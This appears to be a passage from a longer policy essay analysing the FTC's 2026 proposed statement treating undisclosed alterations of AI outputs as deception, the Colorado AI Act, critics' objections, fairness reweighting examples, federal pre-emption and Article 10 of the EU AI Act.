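Users seldom learn which defaults a developer has chosen. On July 1, 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed treating some of these undisclosed choices as deception. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covers companies that market AI, so it could apply to models that predict illness or repayment as well as to chatbots. Much of the dispute over the statement is about whether changing a model's outputs makes them less accurate.

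### The executive order and the Colorado law

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the FTC to describe how federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). It cited Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example of a law that could force models to produce false results.

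Colorado had passed that act in May 2024. According to the FTC, it gave AI companies broad duties to avoid outputs that could have a disparate impact, even when the impact came from a customer's foreseeable use of them. A practice has a disparate impact if it puts one group at a disadvantage without a legitimate justification, whether or not anyone intended it.

On May 14, 2026, about seven weeks before the FTC's proposal, Colorado repealed the original act and re-enacted it in amended form as Senate Bill 26-189. The revised act is the one that matters now, although some news reports mention only the repeal. The FTC objects to the revised act too, because it may still make developers liable for discrimination that results from how customers use their products. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) said Colorado's act appears to "coerce companies into altering the output of their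 AI models". The FTC seems concerned that developers who fear a lawsuit whenever groups get different results may adjust their models until the results look alike.

The public could comment on the proposal until July 31. On August 7, the FTC issued a separate statement abandoning disparate-impact claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). After that, the advocacy group Free Press still described the AI statement as a proposal in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*. US courts generally review only an agency's final actions, so opponents had little to challenge in court at that stage. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, so even if the FTC adopts this one, it would mainly tell companies what the FTC might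 sue them for.

### The Commission's argument

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something that could affect the consumer's decisions. The FTC's argument has four steps:

1. **Expectation.** AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best output that technology and resources allow. Users therefore reasonably expect accuracy.
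2. **Departure.** A company that steers a system towards an aim that users did not request and would not expect departs from what it led them to believe.
3. **Deception.** If the company does not disclose this, it may deceive its users, even if it was trying to obey a state law.
4. **Pre-emption.** A state law that requires such deception conflicts with Section 5, and federal law overrides it.

The FTC describes a hypothetical company that secretly trains a model "to correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts". It distinguishes this from hallucinations, which are false outputs caused by technical limits. Hallucinations would not themselves break the law, but a company could break it by understating how often they occur.

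A company could avoid deceiving anyone by describing its model's aims truthfully. The description would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect, so a sentence in the terms of service might not be enough.

The argument's breadth depends mostly on its claim about what users expect. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that, under this theory, a company may give its chatbot a political slant as long as it does not claim otherwise. The FTC still arrives at a broad rule because it treats general advertising about AI as an implied promise that outputs will have no slant. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, argues that this theory of implied promises departs from the FTC's established policy on deception. User expectations are also a question of fact, and they may differ between someone asking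 a chatbot about history and a bank buying a credit model.

### Whether the original outputs were accurate

Three objections to the proposal often appear together, but they depend on different evidence. One is that models are not accurate to begin with. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), joined by the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia, argues that AI outputs are not inherently neutral. Developers shape them by selecting training data and adjusting the model afterwards, and bias in the data can carry over into the outputs. The comment cites a genetic tool that was less accurate for nonwhite patients because its training data, though large, came mostly from one racial group.

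The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) go further, arguing that a language model has no unaltered state that a developer could return to. After learning from text, a model needs more training before it can reliably answer questions, and people must choose which answers that training rewards. The groups consider accuracy a clear idea for a medical classifier with correctly labelled cases, less clear for a system that rates job applications, and incoherent for a language model's behaviour as a whole. A language model can be accurate in the technical sense of matching the patterns in its training text, but those patterns may not match the world.

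These points refute the executive order's assumption that outputs are truthful until someone alters them. The clinic's unweighted model puts the illness rate at 11% when it is 13%, even though nobody altered it. If a request doesn't specify a fictional chief executive's sex, there may be no true output.

But the FTC's case for deception doesn't depend on that assumption, because it concerns what a company aims to do, not how well it succeeds. A thermometer maker that secretly adds a degree to every reading deceives customers even if the thermometer is imprecise. The three groups also accept that individual facts in a model's answer can be right or wrong, and the FTC's example involves factual questions. The groups' argument is therefore strongest against applying the proposal to open-ended requests.

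### Whether removing bias raises accuracy

Another objection is that removing unlawful bias can make a model more accurate. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of treating any attempt to address bias as a loss of accuracy. The attorneys general say that responsible businesses correct biases to make their products more accurate. They cite iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a US government lawsuit over software that automatically rejected job applicants above a certain age. If age did not predict job performance, removing the age limit would have helped the company find better staff as well as obey the law.

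The attorneys general overstate their case when they say that none of the changes they describe reduces accuracy. Their examples include safeguards that stop chatbots from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. A chatbot that refuses such a request may be withholding a correct answer, though with good reason. The FTC doesn't appear to object to such safeguards. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), the proposal does not treat blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks as a problem.

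Fairness methods can raise accuracy when the records misrepresent a group and lower it when the records are right, so neither side can settle the question with a general rule. Someone has to find out which applies to each model.

### Whether an agency should judge

The remaining objection is that a government agency should not decide which outputs are true. Public Knowledge and its co-signers base this on the First Amendment. They compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent warning. They also argue that the proposal takes sides, because it names "equity" and the correction of historical injustices as suspect aims. A later Commission could use the same power against model outputs about climate science or vaccines.

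This objection would stand even if the FTC were right about every disputed output. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply is more convincing when a company advertises, for example, that its model finds 90% of cases of an illness, because the FTC can compare the claim with test results without judging anyone's opinions. It would be much harder to show that a chatbot's essay on a political dispute was not the "best output". The three groups themselves accept that the FTC may act against specific false statements that cause commercial harm.

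The attorneys general can't use the objection in its broadest form, because they also enforce laws against deception. They agree with the FTC that companies may have to answer for what they tell the public about their models. The objections are also in some tension with each other. If accuracy has no meaning for a language model as a whole, removing bias can't make one more accurate overall. The claim that removing bias can improve accuracy applies to classifiers, factual answers and other outputs that people can check.

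### Weights that restore a known population

Suppose a company sells the clinic's simplest model, which gives everyone the same probability of illness, for estimating the rate of illness in the district. The company weights the records to match the census, which raises the prediction from 11% to 13%, the true rate.

Customers bought the model to learn how common the illness is, and the weights serve that aim, even though the company deliberately altered the output and most customers won't know about the weights. The FTC's claim that users expect accuracy is therefore a reason to use the weights. The argument that the company deceived its customers fails because it has not departed from what they expect. Without deception, there is no conflict with a state law that encourages such corrections.

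If the company knew B was scarce in its records, it would be more likely to mislead customers by selling the unweighted model as accurate for the district. This case therefore supports the attorneys general and shows why a rule against "altering" outputs would be too crude.

However, the weights are accurate only for a stated target. A customer who wants to know how many of the clinic's existing patients are ill needs the 11% figure, and would be worse off with an unexplained 13%. And if ill people were less likely to enter the records, the company could make the correction in good faith and still get the wrong rate. That error might be the kind of technical limitation the FTC excuses, unless the company had advertised the result as exact.

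### Weights that equalise different true rates

Suppose the company has complete and correct records showing that illness is more common in B. It applies Kamiran and Calders's independence weights, which make illness appear equally common in both groups, so the model misses more of B's cases.

If the company sells this model as the best available predictor of illness and says nothing about the weights, the FTC's argument succeeds as far as showing deception. Customers expect accurate predictions, the company has reduced accuracy to pursue another aim, and the omission is material because it affects who gets treatment. The company could not defend itself by arguing that every model reflects human choices, because it knew the true rates and moved its predictions away from them. The case is also a counterexample to the claim that adjustments made to prevent discrimination never reduce accuracy.

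The claim about expectations is weaker for some other products. In Kamiran and Calders's example of a bank, ethnicity predicts repayment, but the bank may have legal reasons not to use it. The attorneys general argue that most consumers expect products to comply with the law. A bank that buys a credit model probably expects to be able to use it legally, even if the forecasts are slightly worse, so it might consider a legally required adjustment part of what it was buying. The FTC could ask banks what they expect, and their answers would matter more than general advertising about AI.

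The August statement, the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, explains why the Commission thinks companies will make such changes. It argues that the only reliable protection against disparate-impact claims is to balance results across groups. It also quotes Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote in a dissent that racial imbalances can result from "any number of innocent private decisions". The concern applies well to independence weights on correct records, because an accurate model gives unequal results and a developer who fears liability might use the weights to even them out, making the model less accurate.

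Although a disparity can be innocent, a particular one may not be. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the disparity in their health-cost study to a poor label and reduced it by using a better one, without requiring equal results. A developer worried about a disparate-impact claim can therefore investigate the cause before deciding whether to balance anything. The law also generally allows a defence for practices that a business needs, though the FTC says this defence often gives companies little protection.

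### Disclosure and pre-emption

Sayyed calls the FTC's view that disclosure can prevent deception an important concession and argues that it undermines the case for pre-empting state law. If a state required the company to equalise its predictions for A and B, the company could do so and tell its customers, obeying the state without deceiving anyone. In a March letter, before the proposal came out, TechFreedom (2026) had pointed out that state consumer protection laws remain valid unless they conflict with federal law so directly that the two cannot both stand.

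So the pre-emption step fails even for independence weights, unless the state forbids disclosure or disclosure could not change what users expect. The FTC might rely on the second possibility, since it asks for notices that work on everyone affected, including employees whose company uses a system on them. Arnold & Porter describes another route, in which federal law can override a state law that is an obstacle to its purpose. The FTC might argue that Colorado's act pushes developers into changes that are hard to explain fully, but it would need evidence that developers respond this way.

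EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) makes the stronger claim that obeying a state AI law can never be deceptive. This goes too far, because a company can obey a law and still lie about its product. The FTC is right that a legal motive doesn't make a false statement true. But the natural remedy is an honest notice, which doesn't require the company to ignore the state law.

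EPIC and the attorneys general have a stronger argument about who can override state law. The FTC accepts that its founding act does not expressly pre-empt any state law. The attorneys general argue that only Congress or the courts can declare a state law pre-empted, and EPIC points out that Congress has failed to pass a ban on state AI regulation, including a ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025. The FTC claimed less in its August statement. It said that the statement does not pre-empt state law, but that obeying state law will not necessarily protect a company from federal enforcement.

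It is also unclear what a sufficient notice would contain. Arnold & Porter asks whether a company could simply say that its outputs comply with anti-discrimination law. That notice would fit both of the clinic's models, so customers couldn't use it to tell whether the predictions described the district. They would learn much more from a notice that the developer had weighted the records to match the census, or had made illness equally common in both groups.

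### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

European Union law regulates training data directly, regardless of what a company has told its customers. Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, including many used for hiring and credit assessment. The article sets separate duties for representativeness and for bias.

The duty about representativeness requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the place and setting of use. Once the developer chooses the purpose, evidence determines which population the data should describe. If a model is intended for the clinic's district, for example, a regulator can compare the data with a census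 of the district and ask why B is scarce. The word "sufficiently" leaves some room, for example to collect extra records from a small group.

The duty about bias requires developers to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Part of this work is factual; for example, an audit could show that doctors had missed half of the illness in B. But what counts as prohibited discrimination depends on anti-discrimination law, and therefore on the values that legislators wrote into it, so a developer can't determine it from a census.

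Anti-discrimination law does not always require equal results. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive, a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage can be lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. A developer who finds that a model flags more people in B than in A would still have to ask whether the difference was justified.

The census weights help meet the duty to use representative data and might also reduce a bias that endangers B's health. Independence weights on correct records work against that duty, because the weighted records no longer describe either group. The duty to address bias could support them only if the unweighted model would lead to prohibited discrimination and changing the data was an appropriate remedy. That would be hard to argue for the clinic, where the weights would deny treatment to ill members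 of B. It might be easier to argue for a lender whose accurate predictions passed on the effects of discrimination by others. Article 10 gives no formula for reconciling the two duties in such a case.

Developers have more time to resolve this than the EU first planned. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.
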